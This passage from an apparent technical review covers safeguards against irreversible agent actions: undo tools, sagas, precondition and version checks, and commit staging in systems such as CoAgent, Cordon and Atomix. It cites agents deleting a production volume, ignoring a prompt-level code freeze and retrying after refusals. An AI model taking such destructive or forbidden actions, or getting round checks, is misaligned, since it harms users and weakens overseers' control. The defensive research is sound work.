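The gains are also hard to interpret, because task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the backward search from the benefit of just blocking more of a weak model's calls. POLAR's scores clearly document why an action looks irreversible, but there is little evidence so far that refusing such actions is the right response.

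### Building the undo into the tool

The easiest way to make a deletion reversible is a soft delete. The tool marks the record as deleted and sets a date for erasing it. Ordinary queries skip marked records, so the data seems to be gone. Until a scheduled job erases the record on that date, anyone with the right permission can clear the mark and restore it exactly as it was.

A soft delete only works for commands that go through it, which is why Railway's 48-hour window did not help PocketOS. It also does not protect data that an agent overwrites, because the old value has no separate record to mark as deleted. And someone has to notice the mistake before the waiting period ends.

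A snapshot copies the whole state at one moment, so restoring it can undo overwriting as well as deletion. The difficulty is deciding how often to take one. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for several agents working on the same data at once, copies files and simple records after every write. The researchers consider this too resource-intensive for a whole database and impossible for a running cluster of servers, because nobody can duplicate a live cluster and later merge the copies. Most large systems therefore take snapshots at intervals, and a restore loses whatever happened since the last one.

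For actions on live systems, Lyu and colleagues build the undo into the tool itself. Their example is the command `DROP DATABASE foo`, which deletes a database called foo. Once it has run, nothing is left from which to work out an inverse, so the tool has to save the necessary information first. Each tool has three parts:

1. `prepare` runs immediately before the action and saves everything the undo will need. For the database, it writes the table definitions and all the rows to a temporary directory.
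2. `exec` carries out the action, which here means deleting foo.
3. `reverse` is a script that restores the earlier state. It would create foo again, rebuild the tables and load the saved rows.

CoAgent can run `reverse` at any time without calling a model, and the agent doesn't have to remember what was in the database or work out how to restore it.

The protection has gaps, though. If foo is a shop's order database, customers may place orders between the copy and the deletion. Those orders would be lost, because CoAgent controls the sequence of the agents' tool calls but not of writes that reach the database by other routes. The shop would also be offline until the restore had finished, and copying a very large database could take hours. CoAgent also clears the temporary directory when the agent's session commits, which makes its changes final, so someone who noticed a mistake the next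 morning would probably be too late to undo it.

Some actions have no `reverse`, and Lyu and colleagues give external email and payments as examples. Developers mark these tools as unrecoverable, and CoAgent delays calls to them until the agents ahead of the caller in its order have committed.

A second agent, the ToolSmith, can write the tools. It can read the target system but not change it. In a test with 71 tasks on a cloud system, the ToolSmith built 25 tools. Twelve made changes, and all twelve got a `reverse` that could run. This is encouraging, but changes to a cloud system are often to settings, such as the number of running copies of a service, and undoing those only requires the old value. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the 71 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an unrestricted command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the list of tools, which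 suggested likely faults to look for, so the higher score is not evidence that undo helped.

The agents that did the tasks had no open command line of their own. A three-part tool offers no protection if an agent can type the same deletion into a shell, as happened in many of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### Undoing a series of steps

Tasks often involve several actions, and undoing the last one may not be enough. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed this problem for databases in *Sagas*. An ordinary database transaction hides its changes until it has finished, then makes them all permanent or none of them. For a task that takes hours, this can block everyone else who needs the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the task into a series of smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which becomes permanent on its own. Each step has a compensating transaction,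 written C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either the whole series runs,

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or it stops after some step *j* and compensates for the steps already taken, starting with the latest:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose the shop's agent tries to send a replacement lamp. It creates an order and reserves a lamp in the warehouse under that order number, but then finds no courier available. The compensations release the lamp and then cancel the order. If the agent cancelled the order first, the warehouse might no longer recognise the number needed to release the lamp. The rollback procedure that Zhai and colleagues print undoes steps from earliest to latest, so it could run into this problem.

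Two systems apply the idea to agents. According to Kang and colleagues, the language model in SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) writes the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow, and the system runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud systems, has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a stack of the actions taken. STRATUS divides a repair into limited groups of actions, saves a checkpoint for each group, and keeps or reverts the group's changes based on a score for the severity of the fault.

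Both systems need some sign that things have gone wrong, and many of these mistakes produce none. The refund to the wrong J. Martin returned a success message, so a saga would have treated the step as complete and never run its compensation. The severity score in STRATUS is an improvement because it reflects the condition of the system and not just error messages, but it was designed for cloud faults and would not register an $80 refund to the wrong card.

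Another weakness of SagaLLM is that the model writing the compensation may rely on the same mistaken assumption that led to the action. If it wrongly assumes that a volume holds only disposable test data, it could reasonably write "create a new empty volume" as the compensation for deleting the volume. The compensation would run without error but recover none of the data. CoAgent's `prepare` step is safer in this respect because it copies what is actually there instead of relying on an assumption about it.

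### Where undo falls short

Even a successful compensating action leaves traces. For example, a charge and its refund both stay on a card statement. POLAR's curators can count an extra audit trail entry as a loss, as they can a cancellation fee, but they must use judgement to put a number on it.

A more serious problem is that others may act on the effect before anyone reverses it. Lyu and colleagues studied a case with two agents on a live cluster. A faulty update had left several services running a bad image (the packaged program that a service runs). One agent listed the affected services so it could repair them. Before it made the repairs, the second agent read the bad image from one of those services and used it to make a trial copy of the service. The first agent then repaired the services on its list, which didn't include the copy. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had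 the bad image.

CoAgent notified the second agent when the original changed. That agent then corrected the copy with a single call, 6.4 seconds after the repair. In five of 100 trials across ten workloads of this kind, an agent misjudged the relevance of such a notice. The method also requires everyone affected to be connected to the system, so it can't help a customer who has already driven to the shop because of a wrong email.

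The undo can also fail, because it has its own credentials and preconditions and the service it needs may be unavailable. Retrying is safe only for some actions. Lyu and colleagues distinguish writes that set a value regardless of what was there from writes that build on the existing state. If an undo sets a price back to $80 and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent can send it again without harm. If the undo is a payment, a second attempt may pay the customer twice unless the payment service detects the duplicate. MCP's idempotent hint marks this difference, if the developer has set it correctly.

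Finally, restoring an old state can erase good work that came after it. Suppose an agent increases the number of running copies of a service from three to five, and an engineer later raises it to eight to handle a surge in traffic. If the system reverses the agent's change by restoring the saved value, it cuts the service from eight copies to three during the surge. CoAgent avoids this among its own agents by undoing the later changes first, then notifying the agents that made them so they can decide whether to try again. It can't do this for changes an engineer makes by hand outside the system.

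### How often researchers test recovery

Few works on agents that keep information between tasks deal with undo. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to such agents and found that 27, or about 6%, offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after something went wrong, or what resources it required.

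The exact count is uncertain because, when a second person independently classified 236 of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as involving rollback. The surveyed works also include benchmarks, earlier surveys and studies of memory alone, so 6% is not an estimate of the share of deployed agents that can undo their actions. Still, the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, so they are less likely to have missed a large body of it.

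The figure of 27 also combines three abilities: correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a partly finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or deletion. Ding and colleagues say the third is rarer than the total suggests, but they don't give a separate count.

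## What can a check catch before the action runs?

A check can stop a mistaken call before it runs without anyone having to notice the mistake, whereas an undo helps only after someone has noticed it. If the check stops a correct call, the agent usually loses only a step. Which mistakes a check can catch depends on what it compares the call with.

Comparing the call with the tool's declared format shows whether it is well formed. A comparison with the live system shows whether the facts that the call relies on are true, and a comparison with the user's purpose shows whether anyone wants the result. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, divide failed calls in much the same way. They call a missing field interface misuse, a well-formed call to a file that does not exist an execution failure, and a well-formed call that does nothing for the task semantic misuse.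 (Their pilot used one very small model that solved none of its tasks, so the distinction is more useful than the results.)

In the online shop, a call to `issue_refund` with the amount "eighty dollars" has the wrong form because the tool expects a number. A refund of $800 on an $80 payment has the right form but conflicts with the payment record. The $80 refund to the wrong J. Martin is a mistake even though it has the right form and matches the payment record.

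### What a schema check rejects

Schema validation compares a call's arguments with the tool's schema. The schema for `issue_refund` could require a payment number and an amount, accept only whole numbers for the payment number and set a minimum for the amount. Some schemas list the permitted values, so that an environment field accepts only "staging" or "production". The check is fast and needs no access to the payment system. A rejected call has no effect, so the agent can correct it and try again.

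A value can have the right type and still be wrong. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing tool calls, has a tool that looks up shares by ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. The argument "Apple Inc." passes the schema check because it is a string. In one test, *Gecko*'s fixed rules caught every error of form, but the language model it added to check for errors of meaning found only 60% to 70% of them, using the tool's description and the task. A stricter schema could reject "Apple Inc." for not looking like a ticker, but it would still accept Microsoft's ticker in place of Apple's.

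Agents seldom recover by themselves from a wrong argument that still fits the tool's schema. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted the first tool call in a task and replaced one argument with such a value, for example Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, one with the swap and one without, the swap raised the share of wrong results from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The swap turned 286 tasks from right to wrong, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. The seven models were older, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and the prompt did not show them the tools' schemas, so current agents may do better.

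### When a tool's interface changes

Developers rename parameters, rewrite descriptions and add tools after an agent is in use. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested how much these changes matter when the tools still do the same thing. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks based on conversations, before and after each change.

| Change to the interface | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
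|---|---|---|
| Description with outdated field names and marketing language | 0.760 | 0.747 |
| Renamed and reordered parameters | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| One extra tool with an overlapping description | 0.757 | 0.710 |
| All of these | 0.763 | 0.713 |

The distracting tool caused most of the errors. A model can handle a renamed parameter by reading the new name in the current schema, but when two tools have similar descriptions, it can choose the wrong one.

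The researchers then added a validator that checked each call's tool name, required fields and structure. If a call failed, the model received a list of the errors and could try again. Accuracy rose from 0.717 to 0.813 on the conversation tasks, and from 0.580 to 0.805 on 200 single-turn tasks with heavier changes. Asking the model again without listing the errors raised accuracy only to 0.727 and 0.610.

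Results on the single-turn tasks varied between models. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 0.635 to 0.845. Llama-4-Scout improved only from 0.635 to 0.665, largely because it often left out the tool's name, so the validator had nothing to check the arguments against. GPT-4o-mini had fallen only from 0.865 to 0.840, and its recovery to 0.860 could be chance.

Most of these failures were easy to detect. On tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had solved before the changes, the validator recognised invalid or incomplete calls in 20 of the 22 new failures on conversation tasks and all 45 on single-turn tasks. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result. When several tools were fully merged into one, the harness rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls, typically because the model still used an old tool name. Rejected calls make the agent much less useful but do no damage.

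Neither result covers a change in what a field means. Suppose the shop's payment service switches `amount` from cents to dollars but keeps the field's name and type. An agent that still sends 8000 for an $80 refund would now request $8,000, and the call would pass the schema check. A rule against refunding more than the original charge would block the refund, but checking it requires the payment record.

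### Preconditions and where to test them

A rule of this kind is a precondition, a statement that must be true for a call to be safe to run. Software engineers often combine it with the action and a postcondition to form a contract, an idea that comes from a method of reasoning about programs called Hoare logic. The usual notation is

{P} a {Q},

which means that if P is true before action *a* runs, Q will be true afterwards. For the refund, P could say that the payment exists, that nobody has refunded it and that the amount is no more than the original charge. Q could say that the service has sent that amount back to the card and marked the payment as refunded.

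*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a formal version for agent tools. Let D(i, s, s′) be true when a tool that receives input *i* in state *s* can produce the new state s′. Adding a precondition gives a restricted tool with

D′(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′).

The restricted tool can do everything the original could, but only when Pre is true. Pre depends on both the input and the state of the system. A schema check is the special case in which Pre depends only on the input.

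*ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that skips a tool if its precondition is false, and accepts the result of a call only if the postcondition is true. The postcondition is tested after the call runs, so it can reveal that a call wrongly deleted data but can't prevent the deletion. The system tests preconditions against its own record of the situation, which it builds from the user's request and earlier tool results, and that record may be out of date.

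The world can change between when an agent reads something and when it acts. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied the term to language model agents. Agents have a wide gap because the model takes time to choose its next action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how a web page can change while a browser agent is deciding where to click. Checking again shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the second check also finishes before the action starts. Only the system that carries out the action can combine the check and the action into one indivisible (atomic) step.

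Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared checking a record before writing to it with making the condition part of the write. They used a PostgreSQL database and 16 operations, such as deleting a stored file or granting someone a role. In one experiment, they forced another change between the check and the write. A program that read the record, checked it and then wrote made unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a program with no check. There were no unsafe changes when the condition was part of the write.

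A separate check works better when changes arrive at random times, because few of them fall in the short gap between the check and the write. In the test with random timing, at most 0.2% of attempts with a separate check ended in an unsafe write. Without a check, in one of the busiest settings, 66.0% of writes based on what the agent had read 0.3 seconds earlier were unsafe. A harness that checks just before the call can therefore prevent most accidents of this kind, but ruling them out requires a check inside the tool.

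The form a constraint takes also affects how it can fail. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints by what can break them. A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake, as the code freeze at Replit did, while one checked by software fails only if the check has a bug. The strongest constraint is a missing capability, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have.

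### How often agents assume something false

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, counted false assumptions in 4,398 runs of a coding agent. They write φ(a) for the facts that an action *a* takes for granted and define the set of violated assumptions in state *s* as

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s}.

An agent that tries to run `reproduce.py`, for example, assumes that the file exists in the current folder. About 8% of calls (9,595 of 120,801) had at least one false assumption. Most concerned files and folders (43.3%) or the modules and names available in Python (41.9%).

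The detector StateMirror infers a call's assumptions from its text and checks them against the live workspace without changing anything. On a test set of 2,508 calls, it caught 72.2% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 sound ones, taking a median of 1.5 milliseconds. Three language models that judged the same calls caught 44.5% to 54.2% of the faulty ones, wrongly flagged 185 to 427 of the sound ones, and took a median of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours StateMirror, because the models had only a summary of the workspace. Still, a model without access to the workspace has to guess whether a file exists, when software could look it up.

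The researchers found their faulty calls by searching for error messages, so nearly all of these mistakes produced one. Catching them early therefore mostly saves time. In a live trial on 79 tasks, StateMirror cut the agent's running time by 15.8% and the amount of text it used by 11.8%, and the agent solved about as many tasks. The assumptions StateMirror tests also tend to be true when an agent is about to destroy something, since a volume, for example, has to exist before anyone can delete it.

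### Shell commands and code edits

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) examined mistakes that raise no error. The study fixed the correct effect of each action in advance, then classed each outcome as a success, a clean failure, or a silent failure, in which the action takes effect in the wrong place without warning. An agent can recover from a clean failure because it receives an error or a refusal.

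The first experiment used 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. One fifth were valid commands from a public collection of examples. Althoubi made the rest by introducing one of four faults, in equal numbers: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an unsupported long option (written with two dashes), or an unsupported short option (written with one dash). The checker used the shell to parse each command without running it, looked for the program on the computer, and compared the options with those in the program's help text.

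Together these checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of all the errors and rejected no valid command. They caught every case of two equally common faults, which made up half of the errors by design, so the share they catch in real use may differ. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the checker had failed to find in the help text. Althoubi suggests blocking a command that fails the syntax or program check and only warning about a doubtful option.

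Most of these commands would have produced an error anyway without deleting anything, because they call programs that don't exist. The checks also don't test whether a command points at the right folder.

The second experiment is more relevant to irreversible actions. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and expressed each in several formats. Some formats gave the line numbers to replace, while others quoted the old code. Before applying an edit, Althoubi changed the file in ways a colleague might, such as adding a line near the top or altering the indentation.

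| How the edit identifies its target | Correct after the file changed | Silent failure after the file changed |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

When lines had shifted by one, line-numbered edits corrupted 99.1% of files. An edit to line 12 raises no error because the file still has a line 12. An edit that quotes the old code fails cleanly if that code is no longer there. Edits that named a function were also unreliable. Even in an unaltered file, 12.7% changed the wrong function because two functions had the same name.

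Exact quotation avoided silent failures partly because the software rejected an edit when the quoted code appeared more than once. When Althoubi had it use the first match instead, about 2% of edits were silently made in the wrong place. Approximate matching was much riskier for edits in two places at once, 39.3% of which failed silently.

Althoubi also built a stricter tool, which accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next best one. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

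Althoubi's study shows that the format of a call can determine whether a mistake goes unnoticed, but it doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes. The errors in both experiments were artificial, and Althoubi tried only 42 commands and nine edits written by a real model, all of which were valid.

### Rewriting the delete call

A volume identifier, like a line number, specifies where to act but not what the agent expects to find there. A call should also include what the agent believes about its target, so the software can check that belief before acting. An edit call can do this by quoting the old code for the software to compare with the file, and a delete call can state what the agent expects the volume to contain.

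As an illustration, take a call that deletes a storage volume by its identifier alone:

```
deleteVolume(id: "vol_83c1")
```

The tool's designer could require two more fields, for the environment that the caller expects and the service that uses the volume:

```
deleteVolume(
  id: "vol_83c1",
  expectedEnvironment: "staging",
  attachedService: "test-database"
)
```

Before deleting anything, the server compares both fields with its own records, in the same atomic step as the deletion.

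| What the server's records show | Bare call | Rewritten call |
|---|---|---|
| Staging volume, used by `test-database` | Deletes | Deletes |
| Production volume, used by `bookings` | Deletes | Refuses because both fields are wrong |
| Staging volume, used by `login` | Deletes | Refuses because the service is wrong |
| Volume shared by `test-database` in staging and `bookings` in production | Deletes | Refuses, if the fields must match every use |
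| Staging volume that `test-database` stopped using an hour ago | Deletes | Refuses because the service is out of date |

A check can reject a call that has the wrong target, has the wrong scope or relies on stale information. At PocketOS, the agent said it had assumed the volume belonged only to staging. If the call had stated that assumption, it would have failed.

Amazon's storage service S3 lets a caller state which account it expects to own a bucket, the container that holds stored files. AWS documents that S3 compares this account with the actual owner before processing the request, and denies access if they differ. The check also works on the call that deletes a bucket. It would not help an agent that picked the wrong bucket within its own company's account, because the expected and actual owners would match.

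The extra fields are useful only if their values come from somewhere other than the record the server checks them against. An agent that looks up the volume, reads "production" and copies it into `expectedEnvironment` will pass the check every time. It is safer for the harness to fill in the environment from the session's settings, in this case staging, so that the agent can't change the value to suit the call.

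### Version checks

Databases and web services have long used a simpler form of evidence, the version number. When a program reads a record, it also receives the record's version number. It sends that number back with its change, and the server makes the change only if the number is still current. This prevents a "lost update", in which a program overwrites a change made since it read the record.

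On the web, the client sends the version in a field called `If-Match`. The 2014 rules for conditional requests, edited by Fielding, cover changes and deletions as well as reading. If the versions differ, the server returns an error, and the client has to read the record again and reconsider, because repeating the same request will fail again. Not all servers support `If-Match`, and Thomson (2025) agreed in a mailing list reply that a server is free not to handle it. A designer who relies on a condition should therefore confirm that the server tests it. S3 is stricter about its owner field in one case. AWS says that if a type of bucket doesn't support the field, the delete call fails with an error instead of ignoring the condition.

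A version check shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to promote a tested data snapshot to live use. The version number goes up if the snapshot later fails validation, which makes the promotion unsafe, but it also goes up if someone updates an audit field, which has no effect on safety. The researchers compared version checks with checks of the actual conditions, such as "validation passed" and "not yet promoted".

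| Check | Unsafe changes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version check inside the write | 0% | 80% |
| Condition check inside the write | 0% | 0% |

The researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes and forced each one into the gap, so the percentages are useful for comparing the checks but not for estimating real accident rates. They also show why an agent that relied only on version numbers could spend much of its time retrying in a busy system.

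The check also works better when the harness supplies the version number. No unsafe change got through when the harness kept the number from the original read, but 4.9% of decisions led to one when the model copied the number into its own call. This happened because a model sometimes wrote a different number that happened to match the new version. Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its calls. These results support having the harness also fill in the expected environment in the delete call.

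A condition check catches only the dangers that its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions did not cover, and the check missed all five every time. In one, the agent deleted a stored file that was marked as unused in its record, just after a new job had begun to refer to it. A version check missed this too, because the reference was in another table and the file's own record had not changed.

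Adding a search of the other table stopped the deletion when the reference was already there, but the search failed in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped. The researchers fixed this by making both operations take the same lock, so that one had to wait for the other. This added about 0.2 milliseconds to a deletion. The rewritten delete call would need a similar safeguard, because a service could start using the volume while the deletion was under way.

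Many existing tools have no written conditions. *Contract2Tool* (2026) has a model infer a tool's preconditions, effects and level of risk from the available information about it. This could save a lot of work, but the model may well miss conditions that the documentation leaves out.

A refusal also has to stop the agent from trying again. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small models in 1,839 cases where no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they received a possibly outdated copy of the record and a message stating only that the version had changed, and 1.6% of the time when the message named the failed condition and its current value. The conditions in that experiment were part of the tool, so a model could not bypass them by editing its call. But with the rewritten delete call, a message that the volume belongs to production would give the agent the value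 it needs to succeed on the next attempt, unless the harness controls that field.

### A valid call that nobody wanted

According to Althoubi, these checks cannot catch valid commands that have harmful effects. The command `rm -r reports` deletes the "reports" folder and everything in it. Its syntax is correct, and the program, option and folder all exist. Nothing in the command or the file system shows whether the user wanted to keep the reports. The rewritten delete call has the same limit. If the PocketOS volume had belonged only to staging, the server would have accepted the deletion even though nobody had asked for it.

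Designers can turn some purposes into preconditions if the system records them. For example, a shop could require the customer's email address before it issues a refund. It could also require a complaint number if it links each complaint to a customer's account.

Many tasks have no such record. A user who asks a coding agent to tidy up a project rarely lists every file the agent should leave alone, so the server has nothing to compare the call with.

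*Proof-Carrying Contracts* allows a contract to include the verdict of an "expert", which can be a language model that assesses requirements too loose for a formal rule. When the expert is a model, the check is only as reliable as the model's judgement. A dry run lists what a command would change without making the changes. This can expose an unwanted deletion, but a person or a model still has to compare the list with what the user wanted.

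## How can actions be held back and released in stages?

Staging postpones the decision about whether to allow an agent's actions until the agent has worked through its task. The harness records each intended effect without releasing it. Software or a person then examines the effects together and either commits them, which makes them lasting or visible to others, or discards them. By contrast, a check on a single call happens while the task is still under way, so it can't take account of what the agent will do next, and there is usually little record of what the agent did before.

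Databases have long handled changes this way, but an agent's actions are harder to hold back than changes to rows in a table. Many affect outside services, and the agent may need the result of one action before it can choose the next.

### A secret on its way to a chat channel

Chen and colleagues designed Cordon for tasks in which each call is reasonable on its own but the combination is harmful. In their main example, an agent investigates why a service failed. It reads the logs, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the on-call engineers on Slack, a workplace chat service. The logs contain an API key, and information derived from the key ends up in the message through the summary.

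A check on any one of these calls would find little wrong, because the agent has to read the logs, summarising them is routine, and the engineers expect a message. A filter on outgoing messages could find the key if the summary repeated it exactly, but might miss it if a command had encoded it.

Cordon examines how the message came about. It gives each tool result an identifier and records which later steps use that result. In the example, this produces the path

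log → summary → Slack message.

Because the log contains a secret, Cordon can treat the summary as secret too and block the message unless the channel has permission to receive it. A strict version of this rule would also block a harmless message that gave only the time of the crash, because that information comes from the same log.

### How Cordon commits a task

Cordon groups a task's actions into a transaction, T. The transaction includes the agent's local writes W, its local deletions D and its outward effects E, such as messages and requests to other services. Whether T is acceptable depends on the conditions at time *t*:

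C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t),

where I_t is what the user currently wants, A_t is the authority the agent has, and P_t is the policy in force. Chen and colleagues write the commit rule as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon may commit a task only if the task as a whole meets the current conditions, every outward effect is still being held, and the local changes can still be undone. The conditions are tied to a time because they can change during the task. For example, a message the user wanted at the start may no longer be valid if the user has since changed the instructions.

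Local changes go to a shadow copy of the workspace. If the agent edits a file and reads it again, it gets the edited version from the copy, while the real file stays unchanged. Outward effects, including the agent's final reply to the user, go to an outbox that records the destination, content, lineage and status of each one.

If the task passes validation, Cordon copies the local changes into the real workspace and releases the approved effects; otherwise, it discards both. A crash is most dangerous halfway through a commit, because some messages may already have gone out. Cordon therefore records what it will commit before it starts, and gives each effect an identifier so that a repeat of the same request can be recognized. After a crash, it doesn't resend an effect unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The shop's harness lacked this protection when it restarted from an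 old conversation and the agent sent a refund twice.

Cordon can protect only what passes through it. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon either rejects the call or records that the call crossed the boundary.

### Forty-five risky tasks

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. The workflows combined five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once, with nine kinds of existing defence, such as prompt-level guards, sandboxes and output filters. With no safeguard, the agent committed a violation in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14 before any damage, detected five afterwards and missed 26.

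The gap is probably smaller in practice. Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapted defences. They derived their definition of a violation from the rules Cordon enforces, so the perfect score mainly shows that Cordon applies its own rules correctly. Each kind of defence also seems to have been tested on only its own five workflows, so the 14 doesn't measure how many several defences would have stopped together.

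Validation also needs a rule that covers the harm. In one workflow, a clean-up command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions. A limit on the number of deletions would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in a single deletion. An outbox alone would not have stopped the refund to the wrong J. Martin either, because the payment number came from a lookup, as it should have.

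Cordon's effect on running time depends on the wait for approval. A workflow averaged 25.6 seconds with no safeguard, 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and always received it, and 23.6 seconds when it rejected risky actions. Cordon also cut the amount of text the model processed by about a quarter. Chen and colleagues attribute these reductions to stopping unsafe runs early, which would seldom happen in ordinary work. Cordon's own share of the running time, which was 22% to 23% without approval waits, is a better guide to its overhead.

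The agent did about as well on harmless tasks with Cordon as without it. On a subset of τ-bench, it scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without, a difference within normal variation. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, it scored 100% with and without Cordon. These scores don't measure how often Cordon delayed a harmless message or asked about one unnecessarily.

In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon discarded staged work in a median of 4 milliseconds and left no stray changes. Restoring the files with Git, a version control program, left a median of 73 differences because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. To make this rollback possible, the prototype copies the workspace before it runs a command, so commands take longer to start in a large project.

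### Waiting for other agents to finish

When several agents share the same orders or files, an otherwise acceptable action can still take effect too early, because the agent may have relied on a record that another agent is about to change. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an effect until earlier work on the same resources has finished.

Atomix gives each transaction an epoch, a number that marks its place in the sequence of work. Each resource, such as an order or a file, has a frontier, which marks how far the work on it has progressed. The orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents, may move a resource's frontier up to *e* only after every transaction with an epoch below *e* that touches the resource has committed or aborted.

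When an agent has finished a transaction, the orchestrator seals it so that nobody can add further reads or effects. The transaction T can then commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T),

where R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or may change, and e(T) is the latest epoch among those reads and effects. Atomix also aborts T if another transaction has changed something that T read.

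Suppose one agent in the shop is cancelling an order at epoch 5. Another agent, at epoch 6, changes the delivery address on the same order and prepares an email to confirm it. The second agent finishes first, but Atomix holds the email because the order's frontier can't reach 6 until the cancellation is complete. The completed cancellation gives the order a new version number. The second agent had read the old version, so Atomix reverses the address change, discards the email and has the agent try again. An agent working on a different order doesn't have to wait, because that order has its own frontier.

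Mohammadi and colleagues call the last step settlement, which differs for reversible and irreversible actions. Atomix runs a reversible action immediately, then either accepts it as final or compensates for it. It holds an irreversible action until the transaction commits. The developer who connects a tool to Atomix decides which treatment the tool receives.

One experiment involved attempts to send 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or another agent had changed the order.

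| Method | Unwanted emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and running the steps again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool labelled incorrectly | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 legitimate emails. Two older methods prevented all the unwanted emails too, but needed about 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The result with the incorrect label matters most for anyone using the system, because the gate offers little protection if a developer gets the label wrong.

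Atomix also prevented conflicts between agents. When four simulated agents worked on the same orders, the version without safeguards averaged about five conflicts per run, such as an order that one agent cancelled and another modified. Atomix had none in 100 runs. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds and had to wait even when working on different orders.

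Atomix's advantage in recovering from faults was less clear. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault while GPT-4.1 attempted 30 retail tasks. The agent finished 57% of the tasks without leftover damage under Atomix and 53% when the harness restored a saved state and reran the steps, which is effectively a tie. It finished at most 7% with the other methods.

None of this ensures that the action is right. In another test, Atomix committed all 22 actions that were in the correct order but wrong in substance. After the researchers added a check just before the commit, it committed none of them. The orchestrator also has to move the frontiers correctly. When it moved them too early, Atomix committed actions in the wrong order in all 200 trials.

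Atomix can't make two irreversible effects happen together, either. If a task has to send both a payment and an email, Atomix releases one and then the other. If the second keeps failing, Atomix can only retry a limited number of times, then stop and report what has already gone out.

### Waiting until a belief is settled

Agents often act on notes that they or other agents saved earlier, and one wrong note can lead to several wrong actions. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates saving a note from accepting it as a belief that agents can act on.

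Suppose an agent looks up order 841 and notes in shared memory that it qualifies for a refund. MemTX stores the note as tentative. Before committing it, MemTX checks:

1. whether the writer's confidence is at least 0.6, on a scale up to 1, or the source's authority is at least 0.9
2. whether the note is still within the period for which it is valid
3. whether it conflicts with another note about the same fact
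4. whether anyone is withdrawing information that it depends on.

While the note is tentative, a gate blocks the refund. The agent can commit the note and try again, or abandon it. If someone later withdraws a committed note, MemTX also withdraws or quarantines the notes based on it, provided their authors recorded the connection.

The gate is less precise than this example suggests. It blocks every irreversible call while certain tentative notes are pending, whether or not the call depends on them. In the strictest risk class, it also requires at least one note that MemTX has marked as safe to act on, but that note can be about something else. The gate also can't check a belief that the agent never wrote down. The shop's agent went straight from the lookup to the refund without writing a note, so this gate would probably have allowed the refund to the wrong J. Martin.

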